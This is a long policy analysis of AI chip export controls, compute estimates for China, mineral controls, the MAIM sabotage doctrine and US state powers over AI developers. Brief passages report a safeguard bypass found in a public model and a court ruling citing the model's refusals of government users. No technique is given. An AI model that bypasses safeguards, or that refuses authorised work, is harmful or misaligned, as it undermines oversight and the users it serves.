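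On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS extended the restrictions to these versions by judging chips on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 fell below the new limit.

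The H20 was still useful for running models. China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that each country in the rule's middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country that aligned its export controls with those of the United States could have imported twice as much. The rule also covered certain model weights. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce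 the rule.

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which has the processing speed of an H100 and more memory. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* lists the conditions: exporters must show that the sales don't come at the expense of American buyers, Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures, and independent testers in the United States must examine the chips. Despite this change, in August the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still considered H200 shipments highly uncertain, while the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips.

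### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that rented foreign capacity would make up about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, and that three-quarters of that capacity was in Southeast Asia. The interim final rule of November 2026 attaches new conditions to the chips in those data centres.

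The rule's worldwide licence requirement for data centres applies once companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo have access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS adds up the capacity at one site or across linked sites that share work, and counts access through an intermediary. The requirement depends on what the supplier knows, but a supplier cannot avoid it by not asking questions, because it must obtain any missing information about a data centre's customers and their owners before shipping.

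The control continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve a local bank, then leases them all to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but BIS regards the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation. WilmerHale points out that this applies to anyone in possession of the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and that American-owned data centres get no exemption. Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, but the supplier must report that use to BIS.

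The licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate and applies whatever the chips are for. American-owned recipients are exempt, provided the supplier reports the parties, products and quantities to BIS every month. When BIS reviews a licence, it considers how well the country enforces its own export controls, which gives governments a reason to tighten them. Malaysia had already begun to do so, introducing permits for moving US-made AI chips in July 2025 (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

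The rule also restricts what foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, may do for Chinese customers. TSMC could previously check a design and establish that it fell outside the controls. BIS now presumes that advanced chips from affected designers are covered, and the manufacturer can no longer rebut that presumption by checking the design. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* cites two people who say that TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Affected designers can generally use only the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Some used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. The foundry restrictions may therefore hurt China's chip designers sooner than the data-centre control hurts its AI developers.

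### Whether BIS had the power to issue it

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing time receives none of these, because the chips stay in the data centre and the customer gets only the results. BIS used the same reasoning in its earlier advice that cloud computing fell outside its regulations.

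BIS now relies on its power over the hardware. Its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a change of customer arguably counts as a transfer. The argument is stronger for new shipments, which are plainly exports, than for chips an operator has owned for years. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition existing operators would break if they continued without a licence. BIS also asserts that earlier rules already required a licence where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it invites companies to report past violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable.

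The record in Congress weakens BIS's case. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, had told colleagues that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A legal challenge would still be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. BIS also relied on that act to skip the usual notice and comment, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

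The government was divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce runs the licensing system, so its reluctance may matter as much as the rule's wording.

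### What 760 chips can train

The threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to a small cluster of about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each. VOA's figure of about 330 more advanced chips is consistent with this, since Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might achieve 40% of their peak speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. The cluster's yearly output is therefore:

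760 chips × 989 trillion operations a second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is nearly three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and just below the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training Llama 3.1 405B on the cluster would take four years, and training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than ten. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek largely did, could at best double the cluster's output.

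Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough capacity to train a model that would have been impressive at the end of 2024, but not one close to the 2026 frontier. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that capacity in a single low-volume order. The licensing threshold restricts training more than everyday use, because a large training run needs fast links between its chips and BIS adds together the capacity of linked sites. A company can answer users' questions from many small, separate data centres.

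### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first collected allegations of missing or diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method, multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, gave 700,000.

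Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chip diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment traces only $510 million to China. In the other, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

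Other researchers have reached similar figures. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But both he and Epoch AI built on an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Purchases can also be very small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that an institute under China's industry ministry had awarded a contract for four restricted A100s, and that Shanghai Maritime University had sought two A800s. Some of these chips may have entered China before the controls, but almost any customs service would miss orders this small.

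### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's computing power differ partly because they count different things. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria estimates supply by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. As a check, a colleague at ChinaTalk estimated demand from the work Chinese systems have to do and reached nearly the same total, but admits to a good deal of guesswork. IFP's later study covers the same categories as Zakaria's. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much larger share, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), but his figure covers computing capacity in general, not just AI chips.

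| Estimate | What it counts | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world total |
| ChinaTalk | AI chips from every source, including rented ones | About 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world total |
| IFP, autumn 2026 | The same sources at a later date | 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027 |
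| Wu Hequan, 2026 | Computing capacity in general | 21% of the world total, against 46% for the United States |

Rented capacity is the hardest part to measure. IFP's 24% share means renting adds about a third to the computing power China has from other sources. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60%. Before BIS issued its rule, IFP expected rented capacity to nearly triple, from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by the end of 2027. If the rule works, the actual figure should be much lower.

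China's domestic chip production adds little AI computing power compared with US production. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States that year.

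SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI's index of many combined benchmarks. IFP's recent figure is 6.5 months. The lag is small given that China has perhaps a sixteenth of America's training compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites IFP's explanation that compute alone would put the United States about 13 months ahead, but distillation recovers roughly half of that lead. Distillation's share is hard to verify because published research and efficient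 engineering would also shorten the lag.

Anthropic also attributes the small gap to distillation and loopholes in the controls, and suggests that ending both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its forecast needs independent support.

The lag does not show what the controls achieved, since nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that the controls have slowed China substantially, but that they affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can concentrate them on one excellent model and still have too few for experiments and for serving customers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues similarly that China needs enough chips in just one laboratory, and that it already has enough to match the scale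 of leading American training runs. On this view, benchmark scores understate the controls' effect on the industry, but they also show that the controls can do little to prevent China from training an excellent model.

Critics reply that restrictions push China to build its own industry. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese firms increasingly buy domestic chips to hedge against future controls. It cites a TrendForce projection that domestic products would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. By August, TrendForce expected them to supply nearly 90% of the high-end market. BOFIT (2026), the Finnish central bank's institute for emerging economies, reports that Chinese developers have responded to the constraints by innovating.

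Domestic firms' market share can rise, however, even if they make no more chips. If a country makes 100 chips and imports 100, domestic firms have half the market. If imports fall to 11 and production stays the same, their share rises to 90%. There is therefore strong evidence that China's purchasing and government policy are shifting toward self-reliance, but much weaker evidence that it is producing more chips. China's decision to restrict the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale again also suggests that selling China more chips would not end its pursuit of self-sufficiency. A critic could answer that the earlier controls had taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers.

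While factories cannot meet demand for AI chips, every chip sent to China is also one fewer for American companies (CNAS, 2026). This is a reason to restrict sales even if China eventually catches up, but it would no longer apply if chips became plentiful.

On balance, the evidence indicates that the controls have greatly reduced how much compute China has but have had much less effect on the quality of its best models. If Chinese firms solve the memory problem, they will be able to supply a protected home market, and the critics' case will become much stronger.

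### China's controls on minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and radio components, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses.

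China began restricting exports of high-tech metals in August 2023, starting with gallium and germanium, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and more that October. These controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war, and a truce then suspended many of the measures for a year.

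On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports, but only until 27 January 2027. Its separate pause on wider rare-earth controls expires on 10 January. Exporters still need licences, so officials can slow shipments without announcing a ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that exports to American military users remain forbidden. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that Beijing had suspended the measures aimed specifically at the United States and kept the rest of its export control system. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the data-centre rule just before the Shenzhen summit, and the short extension keeps that threat credible.

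Mineral controls hurt quickly because buyers have few other suppliers, but they may lose their effect sooner than chip controls. Refiners elsewhere can recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium production if the price is high enough or a government pays them. Western states have funded such projects, though in November 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none to reach scale within a year. Using mineral controls also gives buyers a reason to develop other sources, and critics raise the same objection to American chip controls.

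### Screening investments and acquisitions

A rival that cannot buy a product may try to buy the company that makes it. Governments guard against this by reviewing foreign investments. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, which the Treasury chairs, can examine a deal for 45 days and investigate for another 45 before the president decides whether to block it. A 2018 law also lets it review minority stakes that bring access to sensitive technology. In 2017 President Trump stopped a fund with Chinese state backing from buying Lattice, an American chip designer. In 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, to sell most of its stake in the Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales.

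China can use its competition law to influence deals between foreign chip companies, because large ones that sell in China need its approval to merge. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in 2023 after Chinese regulators did not approve it in time.

States can also screen outgoing investment. US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 barred American investors from funding Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and required them to report investments in developers of models above 10^23. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen in the reporting range. The main reason for such limits is to withhold the contacts and expertise that investors bring, since China can replace much of the money from its own banks and state funds. Screening does not stop engineers from changing jobs or developers from downloading open-weight models.

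### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Export controls and investment screening deprive a rival of inputs for building AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a harsher form of denial, in which states threaten to disable a rival's AI project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

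Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could give one state lasting dominance over the others. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore lose badly whether a state's attempt to build it succeeded or failed, and would rather sabotage the project than let it continue. The threat of sabotage is credible because large data centres are visible and hard to protect. Each state expects this response, so none makes an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by communicating clearly about escalation, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing some transparency. They combine this deterrence with controls that keep AI chips from terrorists and with investment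 in domestic chip production.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds, using intelligence about how close a laboratory is. Progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden in algorithms, so there may be no clear line to enforce, and a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

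Sabotage may also only delay a rival's project. Developers can copy weights and spread work over many sites, and a government that fears attack has reason to hide and fortify its projects, which would also make them harder to monitor for safety. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a delay is valuable if states use it to negotiate, and that the most ambitious projects need too much electricity and too many chips to hide easily.

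The most serious objection is that an attack on another great power's data centres could start a war. A government that knows this may not believe a rival's threat to attack. If it does believe the threat, it may strike first at the rival's ability to carry it out. The case for such threats also depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence would bring decisive power. A state that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, has little reason to risk war over a laboratory. Barnett and Scher, who expect superintelligence to bring decisive power, still did not rate their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario as low-risk.

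## Emergency orders, seizure and state ownership

Governments use chip controls and threats of sabotage mainly against foreign developers. They can do much more to a company on their own territory. Officials can cancel its contracts, demand its records, order it to stop supplying a model, buy its shares or take it over. Many of these measures are quick because a government can direct them at a single company under existing law. The table lists the American versions, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

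| Measure | Main US legal basis | What the state gains | What the owner can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract pressure | The government's freedom as a buyer | Terms of use, data protection, information | Terms that go beyond procurement law or punish speech |
| Blacklisting as a supplier | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 and 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Removal of a product from government systems and contractors' work | Whether the risk fits the statute, lack of notice, motive |
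| Compelled reporting | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Knowledge of what companies are building | Whether the demand serves national defence |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act, Title I | First claim on a company's output | Whether the company sells the item, and on what terms |
| Stop order | Export Control Reform Act | An immediate halt to supply | Whether the statute covers the product |
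| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act | An unpublished invention | The order itself, and compensation |
| Equity stake | Grant or rescue laws, with the company's consent | A share of profits, sometimes votes | Conditions attached to public money |
| Share with a veto | An agreement reached in a foreign-investment review | Power over named decisions | Little, once the company has signed |
| Full nationalisation | A new act of Congress | Ownership and control | Public purpose and the amount of compensation |

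### Pressure through contracts

A company can bargain over the terms of a government contract or decline to bid. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed strict terms for suppliers of language models. After companies objected, it dropped or softened many of the terms. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the final clause applies to new solicitations from 19 October. The clause covers government data, cybersecurity reporting and the AI system's performance, and lets contractors keep ownership of their models.

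Contract terms can also cover matters that have little to do with the product. On 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about any request from Congress concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications when instructed. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that a contractor that refuses could lose its contract or its right to bid for others, while one that obeys could face a subpoena or contempt proceedings. The order applies to AI developers with federal contracts, so it could make it harder for the new Congress to find out how agencies use their models.

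### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Early in 2026 the two sides disagreed over the terms. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree, but it refused.

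Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Read literally, that would have included Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed a narrower formal order, which determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but MeriTalk reported that they could still use it elsewhere.

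Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military procurement code concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. To act under section 4713, an agency head must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply first, but the agency can postpone both if the need is urgent, as Hegseth claimed it was. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the notice on 4 March and the determination only on 19 March.

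Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges to section 4713 orders go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the wider ban and said that a department worried about its chain of command could simply stop using Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the section 4713 order, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

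The final rulings also differed. On 27 August Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it due process. She held that section 3252 did not cover a supplier openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She permanently blocked the designation under that section but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one.

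Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works, and that the statute requires no bad motive. Claude had refused government users' requests several times. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, so officials couldn't be sure it would work when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

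Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Uncertainty about what a model will refuse to do is a good reason for an army not to buy it, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using it for tasks such as drafting reports. The ban on contractors' use is also the part of the order that most punishes Anthropic for the failed negotiation.

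On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until it does, the section 4713 order remains in force and contractors must comply with it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

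DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is a more typical target for supply-chain powers. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including some services other companies built with them. The department published the notice 87 days after the order's listed date, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). DeepSeek has little federal business to lose, so the order mainly protects government systems. Blacklisting puts far more pressure on a domestic company that sells to the government and its contractors.

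### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government a claim on what a company makes, whereas blacklisting the company also deprives the government of its product. Title I lets the president require a company to accept national defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could give a government project priority access to chips or data-centre capacity. Title VII lets officials demand reports and records and question witnesses. Wilful refusal can be punished with a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that obeys is protected from claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

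President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can therefore impose reporting on frontier developers within months and without a vote in Congress, but a successor can end it in a day. A developer could have argued that a peacetime reporting system for commercial models went beyond national defence, but none challenged it in court.

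It is harder to say whether the act can force a company to supply a model. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that this treated Claude as essential to security, which contradicted the threat to blacklist the company, since that treated Claude as a security risk. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were among its regular terms and that a Claude retrained without them was a product it did not sell. The government would have had a better case for demanding the existing model than a new one. No court has ruled on either argument.

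### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest compulsory measure against a frontier developer so far was an export-control order against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, the company released two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and refused many requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

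On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

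Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests of the Amazon finding, less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government published no evidence to check it against. If the tests were sound, nearly all the capabilities the order withheld were available to foreign attackers elsewhere.

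On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For several days, selected organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the safer public version, remained unavailable. The exemption also let companies that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while the Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

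As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic claims that it blocks the reported bypass technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, a large allocation of computing power and prompt reports of serious bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. On the day of the partial exemption, another company announced that it was releasing its new models first to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

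The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. To apply them here, Commerce also had to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where the abandoned Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights, and to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export.

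Both claims can be challenged. The export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, which the letter did not identify. The claim about internet use contradicts the advice on cloud services that BIS gave in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A provision about military intelligence in particular countries also seems a poor basis for a rule that covered a Canadian lawyer. When BIS restricted remote access to chips in November, it relied on its power over the hardware, so it did not need to claim that using a computer is an export.

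Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada and had built its product on Anthropic's models. It sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, calling the harm existential, as Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Anthropic complied with the directive and was not a party to the suit. Courts usually dismiss a request to lift a government order once the order has been withdrawn, so Lutnick's withdrawal of the directive made a ruling on the legal theory less likely. An agency can therefore use a doubtful power repeatedly if it withdraws each order before a judge rules on it.

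The order took effect within hours and ended after 18 days, while the EU's investigation of the July incidents had not reached formal proceedings four months later. It worked because both models ran only on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. The same order could not have recalled an open-weight model. It was also poorly targeted, because it responded to a concern about foreign attackers but cut off every American user as well. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that customers would have had to trace every internal tool that sent requests to the two models. A short stop can still be sensible while experts examine a worrying report, because nobody knows at the start how serious it is. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with fair and transparent procedures.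 The June order came with no published standard, no hearing and no date by which officials had to justify it.

### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publication would harm national security. About 6,000 such orders are in force. Each lasts a year and can be renewed. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. An inventor who publishes despite the order may go to prison.

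The act does little to restrict frontier AI, because officials usually learn of an invention from a patent application and developers keep their best methods as trade secrets. To stop a researcher from publishing a paper, the government would need a court order that satisfied the First Amendment. It obtained an order in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but abandoned the case after others published similar information. Secrecy is practical only while few people know the secret, which is more likely to be true of a developer's weights than of its general methods.

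### Stakes, vetoes and influence without ownership

A government can also try to control a company from inside, as a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $24.80. The stake gave the government very little control, because it came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. Lawyers questioned whether Congress had authorised officials to turn grants into shares, but Intel had agreed to the deal.

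Two months earlier, the government got almost the reverse at U.S. Steel, a single "golden share" that carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, cutting promised investment or sending production abroad. The government received the share as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The legal basis was the review of foreign investment described in the previous section, so a purely American AI developer would have to agree to such a share for some other reason. European governments have used golden shares since the privatisations of the 1980s, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several for restricting the free movement of capital.

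The Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia without buying any of the company. Nexperia is a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips for cars and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act because he feared the owner was moving technology and production to China. His order, meant to last a year, barred the company from moving assets or changing its management without his approval. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the Chinese chief executive and placed nearly all the shares under a trustee.

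China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America began to run short of them. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks, though the court's measures continued. Dutch law had given him control of the company in the Netherlands but no power over the factory in China. A state that seizes a frontier developer could have the same problem with foreign data centres, chips or investors.

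China's government influences companies through very small shareholdings. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. State bodies have taken similar special management shares in units of Weibo and Alibaba. Companies must also allow Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and party rules require a branch wherever there are at least three party members. These arrangements give officials early knowledge of decisions and a voice in them, but the state's greater power does not depend on them. Regulators did not need a special share to halt the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start.

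A 1% stake would give the government much less control in the United States, where a company can sue the regulator and win. Intel's case also suggests that control depends less on the size of a stake than on the rights attached to the shares and the government's other powers over the company.

### What the Constitution allows

Full nationalisation would be a form of expropriation, in which the state takes private property. In the United States, it must overcome two separate limits.

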